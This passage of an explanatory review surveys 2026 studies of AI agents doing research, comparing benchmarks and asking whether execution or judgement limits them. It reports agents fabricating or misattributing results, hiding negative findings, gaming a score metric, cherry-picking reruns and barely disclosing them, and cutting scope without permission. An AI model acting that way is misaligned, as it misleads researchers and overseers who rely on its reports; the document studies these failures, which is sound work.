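The human reviewers mostly found the invented results by reading the papers and noticing values that made no sense, such as a score of 0.65 for random guessing where about 0.5 was expected. The automated judges could also read the code, and they found more cases. A more careful or luckier agent could have invented a number that no one reading only the paper would question.

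### Reviews with and without the code

A year later, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of review on a larger scale. Its test, ResearchArena, gave three coding agents 13 computer-science topics and three attempts at each. The agents chose their own questions, ran experiments and wrote 117 papers. Their instructions required every number in a paper to match the recorded results.

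An automated reviewer that reads only the manuscript scored each paper on the ICLR conference's scale. The three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code and logs. Finally, two team members checked each paper against its files by hand.

| Agent | Score from manuscript alone | Score with code and logs | Paper contradicts its files | Fake or faulty references | Too little evidence |
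|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (Kimi K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

When reviewers saw only the manuscript, Claude Code's papers scored about the same as the average human submission to ICLR 2025 (5.42). Once reviewers could see the files, Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference.

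Access to the files may not explain the whole drop, because the two kinds of review used different reviewers and different instructions. But a generally harsher reviewer would lower all the scores without changing their order, and here the order changed. Kimi Code's papers on topics that needed a graphics processor scored 0.20 points higher than its other papers when reviewers saw only the manuscript, but 0.50 points lower when reviewers had the files. Experiments on graphics processors are harder to run correctly, and reviewers who see only a polished paper can miss the problems.

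A score near the human average is also poor evidence that a paper is good, because the manuscript-only reviewer distinguished accepted ICLR papers from rejected ones much less clearly than human reviewers did. It gave accepted papers 5.59 on average and rejected ones 5.34, a difference of 0.25 points. Human reviewers' scores for the same two groups differed by 1.52 points.

The three agents failed in different ways. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, 13.2 per attempt, but spent the least time on the work. It sometimes invented results or reported baselines it had never run. Codex planned 5.7 experiments per attempt and often presented its work as a pilot study. Its papers rarely contradicted their files, but 41% contained too little evidence, such as results from a single small dataset or one random seed.

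More computing power did not help. When the team reran Codex on the graphics-processor topics with eight much faster processors, its average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

### Forty-five ways to fail

Zhang and colleagues sorted problems into a few broad groups. AutoResearchEval, a benchmark Fei and colleagues published in August 2026, gives a much finer breakdown. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent is given what earlier work had established and what remained unexplained, but not the method or findings of the study behind the task. Eight agents each attempted every task once, producing 800 trajectories.

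Experts read complete trajectories, wrote down what went wrong and grouped their notes into 45 failure patterns. An automated judge with access to each run's code, logs, data and report then labelled all 800 runs. It counted each pattern at most once per run and recorded 12,712 failures, about 16 per run. The taxonomy groups the patterns by the stage where they appear and by four root causes.

| Root cause | Share of recorded failures | Examples, with the share of runs affected |
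|---|---|---|
| Scientific integrity and alignment | 33.5% | Overclaiming while hiding negative results (78.1%); a test that could not have shown the method to be wrong (69.0%) |
| Grounding and faithfulness | 31.0% | Conclusion that the method does not support (77.5%); code that departs from the described method (72.1%) |
| Cognitive depth and adaptability | 27.6% | Serious flaw found, conclusion reported unchanged (82.5%) |
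| Engineering robustness | 7.9% | Crashes, numerical errors, files never written |

In the most common pattern, an agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and then reported its conclusion unchanged. One agent tested whether a simple, interpretable model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load as well as a neural network, and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything. Its R² was 0.076, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and the agent noted that such networks typically exceed 0.6.

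In its self-review, the agent wrote that the comparison rested on a baseline that was "almost certainly broken" and that the headline finding was "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a simple baseline. Instead, it left the warning in the review section and opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure. The arithmetic was right and the code ran, but the comparison showed only that the neural network had failed to train.

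An agent can also correctly identify what is wrong and still not change how it spends its time. Another agent had to recover physical parameters in six problems, and its score was the average over all six. It noted that one problem, with a score of −12.1, was pulling the average down. After one failed attempt to fix it, the agent went back to a problem on which it already beat the reference and raised its score there from 0.38 to 0.79. This added 0.07 to the average, while halving the deficit on the worst problem would have added about 1.

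### How reliable are these percentages?

Fei and colleagues checked the automated judge against experts on 50 trajectories. About 15% of the failures it reported were false alarms, and it missed about 19% of those the experts had found. These errors roughly cancel out in the total but may not for any single pattern, and the team did not publish agreement for each one. The team considers the labels for cognitive depth the least certain, and the 82.5% figure comes from that group.

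The percentages also don't measure severity. A run counts towards the 72.1% whether the agent replaced the whole method or changed one setting without mentioning it.

Most of the eight agents also used models that newer ones have overtaken, and some of these models, such as GPT-5 mini, were small even for their time. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.8, still averaged 14 recorded failures per run, compared with 18 for the weakest. The gap was much wider for invented results, which the judge found in 3 of Claude Opus 4.8's 100 runs and in 36 of Qwen3.7-Max's. Better models seem to have largely stopped making up numbers while continuing to draw conclusions that their experiments do not support.

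Fei and colleagues ran each model in only one harness, and six of the eight in Claude Code, so their results can't show whether the models or the harnesses caused the patterns they found. They conclude that the models did, because all eight agents showed similar patterns. But their explanation of the most common pattern also points partly to the harness, since nothing in the system required an agent to revise its report after finding a flaw.

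An explicit score does not solve the problem. On the 30 tasks with a numerical target, some agents gamed the metric. In two runs that the team examined closely, the agent obtained its score without doing the research the task called for, and the team marked both invalid. Neither run crashed, so a benchmark that recorded only the score would have counted both as successes.

### Are engineering faults only 7.9% of failures?

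The 7.9% figure may understate implementation problems because it includes only engineering robustness failures, which are crashes, numerical errors, failed commands and missing files. The taxonomy classifies code that departs from the described method under grounding and faithfulness, although it places that failure in the execution and implementation stage.

By the definition used so far, however, unfaithful code is a failure of implementation. It occurred in about 577 of the 800 runs. Adding these to the roughly 1,004 engineering faults gives

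(1,004 + 577) / 12,712 = 12.4%.

Circular tests, which could not have shown the method to be wrong, also appear at the implementation stage but count as a failure of integrity. Including them raises the share to 16.8%. One could reasonably leave them out on the grounds that designing a test that can fail is a matter of scientific judgement.

Only 7 of the 45 patterns concern engineering, so engineering would account for 15.6% of the failures if all patterns were equally common. Its actual share, 7.9%, is about half that. Engineering faults are therefore less common than other kinds even after allowing for the number of patterns, but the gap is smaller than the split of 7.9% to 92.1% suggests. The counts also don't measure how much damage each failure does. A single crash can end a study, while an exaggerated sentence in the discussion may do little harm.

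A mismatch between code and paper can also come from an error in either one. An agent may write the wrong code but describe the method it had planned, or it may sensibly change the method during the work and forget to update the text. Fei and colleagues found that agents tended to write up the work they had meant to do. *Beyond the Text* (2026) points out that mismatches can arise without any intention to deceive, because an agent revises its manuscript, code and settings many times and these can drift apart.

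The engineering share alone therefore can't show that implementation has stopped being a bottleneck. It shows that agents now fail more often because nobody, including the agent, acts on a problem already visible in the files than because something visibly breaks.

### Open problems set by scientists

In ResearchArena the agents chose their own questions, so a weak paper could reflect a weak idea. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, removed that possibility by recruiting ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose 15 follow-ups to their own papers. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. The subjects include quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry and materials science. One task is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes wrong.

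Each scientist also set the conditions a successful paper had to meet. Claude Opus 5 drafted the detailed instructions and grading criteria from the scientists' answers, and the scientists then made 112 edits. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and all the conditions, so they knew what they would be graded on.

Agents could use the internet and had no time limit, and for six of the problems they had a machine with eight high-end GPUs. When an agent stopped, the harness restarted it up to five times so that it could check and improve its work.

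An automated judge, GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, graded each paper on three conditions:

- Integrity: the paper contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims.
- Completeness: the agent delivered all the required files and records.
- Sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

Each condition consists of many separate criteria. For condition k, the score is

p_k = (criteria passed) / (criteria that apply).

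Under strict grading, a paper meets the condition only if p_k = 1. Lee and colleagues also report a looser version that requires p_k ≥ 0.9. A paper is valid if it meets all three conditions under strict grading.

None of the 135 papers was valid, and 114 failed on integrity. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers met each condition.

| Agent | Integrity, strict | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, 90% | Paper and code disagree |
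|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete under strict grading, and no paper was sufficient.

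The most frequent integrity problem was a mismatch between paper and code, which affected 90 of the 135 papers. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 papers falsely claimed that work had been completed. Only two cases involved results that were written directly into the code and presented as computed.

Newer models seem to write papers that match their code much more often, as the last column of the table shows. Paper and code disagreed in all 15 of Claude Opus 4.8's papers, but in only five of Claude Opus 5.5's and none of GPT-6 Astra's. Progress on the science is harder to see, since GPT-6 Astra missed the scientists' targets on 9 of the 15 problems, as many as Claude Opus 4.8. Some of those targets may be unreachable, because these are open problems and no human team has attempted them under the same conditions.

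### Why more time did not help

Lee and colleagues read 64 trajectories to see why agents with generous resources produced so few good papers. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement, then documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution. In 21, it reduced the scope of the work without permission.

In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that all the experiments had finished, using the launch script's list instead of the original plan. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, even though four planned experiments had never started. Every later check repeated the error because the agent trusted the program.

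Longer runs were no better. The median run took 1.3 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 19.5 hours for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The slowest agents were among the weakest, but this reflects differences between agents more than the effect of time, since longer runs by the same agent did not score clearly higher or lower.

### How much depends on strict grading?

Requiring a paper to pass every criterion is a strict test. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, reanalysed the published judgments and counted 2,376 verdicts on integrity criteria, or about 18 per paper. If an agent had an independent 90% chance of passing each criterion, only 15% of its papers would pass all 18 (0.9^18). Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90.4% of its integrity criteria, and 27% of its papers had no violation. That is higher than 15%, probably because its violations were concentrated in certain papers.

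Strictness matters even more when judging completeness. Of the 135 papers, 128 lacked some required file or record, such as a dated plan or a separate training log for each random seed. Scientists do not usually reject a finding just because a dated plan is missing, but without such records it is hard to show that the agent chose its method before seeing the results.

Most of the papers would still fail under looser grading. Six of the nine agents had no paper that passed even 90% of the integrity criteria. Lee and colleagues do not say how many papers met all three conditions at the 90% level, but the separate counts show that at most 8 of the 135 papers (6%) could have: up to four by GPT-6 Astra, three by Claude Opus 5.5 and one by GPT-5.6 Sol.

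### The judge was also the best performer

GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, and came first. Language models can recognise and favour their own writing, so this result needs to be checked for bias.

Lee and colleagues asked the original scientists to assess papers without knowing which agent had written them. The scientists made 41 judgements about whether a paper had achieved its aim, and the judge agreed with all of them. They also listed 133 major weaknesses. The grading criteria covered 94% of these, and the judge agreed with the scientists on 83% of those covered. These results are reassuring evidence that the judge notices real faults. Because the comparison started from the scientists' criticisms, it is weaker evidence on whether the judge also reports faults that aren't there. It also can't reveal favouritism towards GPT-6 Astra, because it included none of that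 model's papers.

In a better test, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, a rival company's model, regrade 30 of the papers using the same criteria.

| Developer of the agent | Integrity criteria failed, GPT-6 Astra as judge | Integrity criteria failed, Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges put OpenAI's agents first by a wide margin, so favouritism is unlikely to explain their lead. Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient overall, especially towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference in leniency between developers was not statistically significant in such a small sample.

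The pass rate is less certain than the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 papers on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. A different judge would probably have failed fewer than 114 papers, but the sample deliberately included papers that had passed the first time, so these figures can't give a corrected total for all 135. Nobody has checked which judge agrees more with the experts on the criteria where the two disagree.

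### Real numbers in the wrong place

Many of the integrity-check failures were less serious than fraud. One agent wrote that it had trained a model for 400 epochs (passes through the data) when the logs showed 320. Another reported ten random seeds after running nine. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' reanalysis, papers failed 52% of the criteria on whether code and text agreed and 38% of those on whether numbers could be traced to their source, but only 1% of those on hard-coded results. Selective reporting was also rare in these judgments, at 5%, although it inflated agents' results in InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI.

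Two members of the team then labelled 256 individual numbers from 18 of the papers. They set aside those that were not results, such as chosen settings, and found that 53 of the remaining 211 lacked proper support. For 47 of the 53, the same value appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other six had no visible source. After adjusting for how it had drawn the sample, the team estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed values like those 47.

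Some of the mix-ups are easy to recognise. One agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new quantum method, but in its files that value belonged to the baseline. Others reported the result of a single seed as an average over several, or a standard deviation as a mean. Such errors can reverse a conclusion even when the agent ran every experiment and saved every result correctly.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical failure is misattribution rather than invention, but another of their results makes this less certain. They altered the final digits of reported numbers so that the new values were certainly wrong, then searched for these in the agents' files. About 88% matched something, because the files contain so many numbers. An invented value would therefore often match by coincidence, and the annotators could have labelled it as misattributed. In one case, a reported overhead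 of 1.57 matched only a step's logged run time of 1.57 seconds. The recognisable mix-ups show that misattribution does occur, but its true share could be well below 81%.

The six numbers without a source are also ambiguous, because the files alone can't show what an agent intended. It may have calculated a value while writing and never saved it, or copied it from an earlier paper.

If an agent invents numbers when an experiment fails, as Claude Code did in 2025, the missing result still has to be produced. But if it attaches a real number to the wrong experiment, the correct value is usually already in the files, and [a later section](#) on reliability covers ways to find it.

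### Do people's papers match their code?

People also make reporting errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a check of roughly 250,000 p-values in psychology papers, which found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. Code written by people also often fails to run. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) describes a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers from four leading security conferences. Of the available code, 44% ran, and about 18% of all the papers had working code available.

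Conferences that inspect code usually check whether it can produce results, not whether it produced the numbers in the paper. Code that doesn't do what the paper says could pass such a check, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

None of the 2026 studies audited human papers in the same way as the agents' papers. Zhang and colleagues scored 200 human papers, but only from the manuscripts. The audits show that most agents' papers can't be trusted without their files, but not how much worse they are than papers by people. Auditing human work would be harder, because researchers rarely keep a record of every command they ran, while agents leave one automatically.

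## Is the bottleneck execution or judgement?

Two tests of agents in 2026 led researchers to seemingly opposite conclusions. One group gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and found that the agents could do the engineering but lacked the judgement for research. Another group asked agents to match a published training method and concluded that executing ideas was still a bottleneck. It helps to weigh these claims by asking what evidence would show that one stage of a study limits the whole.

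### How to find a bottleneck

Suppose a study succeeds only if the idea is good enough, the implementation works and the agent judges its evidence well. If the chances of these are p_i, p_e and p_j, each given that the others go well, the chance of success is roughly

P = p_i · p_e · p_j.

With p_i = 0.5, p_e = 0.9 and p_j = 0.1, the study succeeds 4.5% of the time. Perfect execution would raise this only to 5%, and perfect ideas would raise it to 9%. Perfect judgement would raise it to 45%, so judgement is the bottleneck.

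Finding the bottleneck therefore means improving one stage while holding the others fixed and measuring how much the outcome changes. A low score on one stage is weaker evidence, because that stage may just be harder. In PaperBench, for example, people also scored much lower on running experiments than on writing the code.

The test can mislead when two stages are weak. If p_e and p_j are both 0.1 and p_i is still 0.5, perfecting either of the two weak stages raises the success rate from 0.5% to 5%. That is a tenfold gain, but a researcher who ran ten studies before the change and ten after it would probably see all twenty fail.

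The same reasoning applies to speed. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, refer to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction a of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

If engineering takes half of a project's time and agents do it 100 times faster, the whole project is still less than twice as fast.

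Some of the experiments described earlier pass this test for ideas. The Stanford group held execution roughly fixed by having people carry out both human and agent ideas, and the agent's ideas lost their lead over the human ones. ResearchGym and Wu and colleagues' InnovatorBench instead gave agents the original researchers' idea, and the agents' overall results were still poor. In Chen and colleagues' search for ways to reduce faults such as deception, starting from a human idea made no difference.

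These experiments separate the idea from everything that follows it, but not writing and running the code from judging what the results mean. The 2026 studies disagree about which of those two is the bottleneck.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation because the agent works on a question that a human team has studied in a paper not yet published. The agents therefore could not find the answers online or remember them from training. The two papers used were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Their authors wrote out the questions without hinting at a promising approach, and helped set budgets large enough for a serious attempt.

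The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. They had a virtual machine, web access and rented GPUs, and could hand tasks to subagents, other instances of the model with their own prompts.

The first question, from the "Personas" paper, was whether traits such as formality can be measured and controlled through a language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. One can train a model to be more formal, then subtract its original weights from the new ones. The difference is a direction that should make the model more formal when added to its weights and less formal when subtracted from them.

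The second question concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. It learns from labelled examples in its input, and its accuracy can drop unnoticed when new data differ from those examples. The agent had to design an alarm for such drops. The alarm had to work without the correct answers for the new data and use something specific to this kind of model.

The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers on a standard conference form.

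| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents handled the engineering much better than people close to the project had expected. Nine of the twelve collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand thought an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve, but the agents ran hundreds of experiments. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the agent found the cause and fixed it. The only technical obstacle that needed human help was a bug in OpenClaw.

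The team also found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted experiments to reach a more attractive conclusion. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

The engineering was complete, but it may not have been faithful. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, pointed out that it describes its alarm in two incompatible ways. The agent also wrote its own version of a competing method, D3M, although the original code was public. If that version was weaker than the original, the comparison would be biased in favour of the agent's method.

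### Where the research went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours reading the logs and identified five kinds of failure. The first was poor judgement about what counts as good evidence. In the TabPFN run, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, mostly on data it had artificially altered. When none of them worked, it concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen agreed from experience that these signals don't work, but called the wider conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy. The paper's fallback alarm, which doesn't use the model's internals, scored 0.76 at telling harmful changes from harmless ones, but its score fell to 0.60 on real changes in data (0.5 is chance).

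The Personas agent chose five traits by hand: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list for that trait. But it had trained the models on text typical of each trait, so they could score well just by picking up the vocabulary. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, called this measure "potentially circular".

Both agents also rejected promising hypotheses after experiments too small to test them. Suppose a new method raises accuracy from 70% to 75%, and an agent tests the old and new methods on separate sets of 100 examples. A standard significance test would detect the improvement only about 12% of the time. With 2,000 examples per method, it would detect it about 94% of the time. Changing the sample size may take one line of code, but the agent has to realise that the first experiment was too small.

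The second failure was that the agents didn't solve problems creatively once their first ideas had failed. The reviewers thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. When these failed, the agents mostly retreated to smaller claims. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

The agents also failed to backtrack. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never resumed the search for a working alarm. It routinely used subagents for other work, and could have given this problem to one with no record of the failed attempts. Lee and colleagues, whose agents worked on ideas supplied by scientists, also name insufficient backtracking as one of the main reasons for failure.

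The fourth problem was poor use of time and money. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It spent just over a third of its model budget, and the TabPFN agent spent about 40%. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text about people, who work more slowly.

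Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. Each agent also had credit for one review from a paid service, its best available reviewing tool, but only one agent used the credit.

### Good criticism that changed little

One part of the shadow evaluations partly tests judgement. Each agent could send its drafts to a subagent acting as a referee and to outside AI reviewing tools. This gave it criticism it might not have produced on its own, without changing its engineering ability.

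The AI referee's criticism was often accurate. In its last review of the TabPFN paper, it wrote that a negative result for six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage", which is close to Nguyen's main objection. For the Personas paper, it questioned whether a fixed word list could measure a trait at all. The referee did not recommend acceptance in any round. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and seldom redesigned the experiments.

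So the agents had much of the criticism they needed but used it poorly. Similarly, the most common failure in Fei and colleagues' larger sample was that agents found a serious flaw and left their conclusion unchanged.

However, the feedback was worse than an expert's. It listed the most damaging flaws alongside many minor ones, and its usual verdict was "weak reject", which may have suggested that small repairs would be enough. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. It is also unclear whether the AI referee can recognise good research, because both papers were poor and a referee that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

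### Would a better harness have helped?

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether OpenClaw had caused the problems. Whenever the agent stopped early, a second copy of the model reviewed the paper and told the agent to keep working. The agent again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution.

It managed its budget badly in a different way. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and left nearly 100 hours unused. By the time it began testing its best candidate at scale, it had spent most of the money. It did find and use a dataset with a real change in distribution, which was an improvement on the first two runs.

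Cong Lu, a co-creator of the AI Scientist, thought the harness had too few guardrails and that a more restrictive one, like the AI Scientist's, would easily solve some of the problems, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news story. This is plausible for page limits and time spent exploring. The team had barred the agents from starting to write in the first 48 hours, but a subagent could waive the rule by declaring the exploration sufficient. A stricter harness could remove that exception. It would be harder to write a rule that makes an agent use the extra time to think of a better experiment.

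The team had little success improving the harness. They gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of some trial runs and asked it to prevent the failures recorded there. The model made broad changes based on a single example, much as the research agents had done. More reasoning helped somewhat. In trial runs without the extra reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers, but its basic weaknesses were the same.

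### How far can two papers take the argument?

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and both came from one field. The reviewers were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had their own answers to the same questions. Africa wrote, in a side comment he meant to leave out of a formal review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". An agent could miss that point and still do worthwhile work. But many of the complaints, such as the one about the circular measure, don't depend on which approach the reviewer prefers.

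The design may also have encouraged weak negative results, because the agents had to hand in a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Some members of the team disclose, as a possible bias, that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The published diagnosis is a lack of creativity, but some co-authors think the agents became locked into an early belief and could not use the feedback.

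Some of the supporting evidence is already out of date. Kirgis and colleagues pointed to a complex board game at which models such as Claude Opus 4.8 did not improve even after 30 attempts. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou has since found that three newer models (Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4) improved substantially over ten games. Learning from failed games is related to rethinking a research project, though not the same, and models seemed to lack this ability a few months earlier.

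The shadow evaluations don't strictly identify a bottleneck, because nobody improved one stage and measured the effect. But if the agents could already run whatever experiments they chose, being better at running them would have helped very little. Apart from the doubts about faithfulness, then, implementation in the narrow sense was not the obstacle for these two questions.

### A published method as the target

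*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. They had to beat a strong existing method, so the task came with a score.

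Epoch expressed the results as a share of SDPO's improvement:

share = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score).

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35%, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains that fell outside the task, the figure dropped to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

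Both agents overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results. If ten runs differ only by chance, the best will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a useless method can appear to work. Both agents recognised in their logs that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its own.

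In the shadow evaluation, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. The harnesses and instructions differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the same model may be more likely to inflate its results when it has a number to beat.

### What if the agent already knows the answer?

Epoch's next results are a more direct test of the bottleneck, because the models largely didn't need to come up with the idea themselves. While Epoch was preparing its report, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models seemed to remember its details, but none of them matched the original result.

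GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any agent, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its report, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several negative results and gave up. Epoch gave the text of the paper to the older Fable 5, which also fell short of the original score.

Owen and Bye take this as a sign that executing ideas, as well as generating them, remains a bottleneck. That is a fair reading if "executing" means everything after the idea, because an agent that knows the method and still can't match it must be failing at a later step. But the results don't show whether it can't write the code, can't find the right settings or gives up too soon.

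They also don't show that ideas have stopped mattering. GPT-6 Astra outperformed the agents that had never seen SDPO, and Epoch attributes most of its score to memory. But Astra is also a newer model than GPT-5.6 Sol, so its greater ability may explain part of the difference.

Kirgis and colleagues left Fable 5 out of their main tests because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits also applied in Epoch's test, they may have lowered the model's scores both with and without the paper. InnovationEval is also very narrow so far, like the shadow evaluations, with only one method as its target.

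### Evidence from more runs

A larger set of runs supports the view that judgement is the bottleneck. *NeuriCo* (2026) describes an open-source system that takes an idea, reviews the literature, gathers data and other resources, runs experiments and analyses the results. Over 20 weeks of a public competition, its developers ran agents 180 times on more than 60 machine-learning ideas. The agents were good at summarising literature, selecting data and statistical analysis, and they reported null results honestly. The developers conclude that agents "execute well, but they cannot judge research quality".

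The number of ideas makes this pattern harder to dismiss as an accident of two badly chosen questions. But the summary only describes recurring strengths and weaknesses. It doesn't isolate the effect of improving one ability while the others stay fixed, so by itself it can't show how much the research would improve if the agents had better judgement.

Judgement can also be measured without asking an agent to run anything. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers tended to agree on which was better. A typical researcher would pick the preferred proposal an estimated 77% of the time, while Fable 5 picked it 60% of the time.

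With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%, so the model may have done little better than chance. This is good evidence that the model is weak at choosing between proposals, but it doesn't establish that this weakness limits whole projects, because noticing three days into a project that an experiment was too small is a different skill.

Chen and colleagues' agents did much better, on a task where a benchmark score replaced much of the judgement. This fits the idea that agents struggle most when they have to judge the evidence for themselves. But agents did badly on InnovationEval, which also supplied a score, so a score can't be sufficient. Chen and colleagues' agents probably did better partly because they were compared with a few hours of human work, whereas Epoch compared its agents with the finished result of a research project.

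### One mistake with two names

The rival conclusions differ less than they seem to, because the researchers define "execution" differently. The 2025 position paper uses the broad sense. Owen and Bye contrast executing an idea with having one. Kirgis and colleagues separate engineering from creativity, judgement and the ability to change course, and *NeuriCo* also treats judging quality as separate from execution.

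Whether the bottleneck is execution or judgement depends a lot on how the two are defined, as Fable 5.1's attempt at SDPO shows. The model implemented the method, saw no improvement and dropped it. A negative result like this can mean that the method doesn't work or that the code has a bug, and the agent has to decide which is more likely.

Suppose a working method shows no gain on the first try half of the time, because of bugs or bad settings, and a useless method shows no gain 95% of the time. For a published method that an agent has good reason to trust, the initial probability that it works might be 0.9. After one failed attempt, it is

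(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.83.

The agent should therefore look for a bug. For a new idea with a 0.1 chance of working, the same calculation gives about 0.06, and moving on is usually sensible. Further failures would lower both figures, but rerunning the same faulty code adds almost no evidence.

These probabilities are invented, but they show why implementation requires judgement. An agent that concludes from a failed replication that the method doesn't work will abandon good methods, however well it writes code. It could be correct to say both that Fable 5.1 failed to execute SDPO and that it misjudged its evidence.

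The same goes for the TabPFN agent's weak experiments. Deciding that a test is too small to reject a hypothesis is both part of carrying out a study properly and a matter of scientific judgement. The shadow evaluations therefore support the 2025 claim only in its broad sense.

There is still disagreement about how much improving agents' coding alone would help. Judging by Kirgis and colleagues' logs, it would probably have helped little in their two projects. It might have helped in Epoch's test, since a bug could have caused Fable 5.1's negative results. Reading the code would show whether there was a bug, and reading the log would show whether the agent looked for one.

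A shadow evaluation could be adapted to test whether judgement or execution is the bottleneck. In one version, an agent would do all the engineering while an experienced researcher decided which experiments to run, when a result was convincing and when to start again. In another, the agent would make those decisions and skilled engineers would carry them out. If only the first version produced much better papers than an agent working alone, judgement would be the bottleneck. If only the second did, execution would be. If neither did, the agent might be too weak at both for help with only one to make a visible difference.

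## What makes agents' implementations more reliable?

An agent can fix only the errors it notices, so most methods for making implementations more reliable are ways to expose more errors. They include running the code, comparing it with a plan made in advance, and tracing each number to the file it came from. Each method misses some errors, and researchers have rarely measured the effect of one method by itself.

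### Running the code and returning the errors

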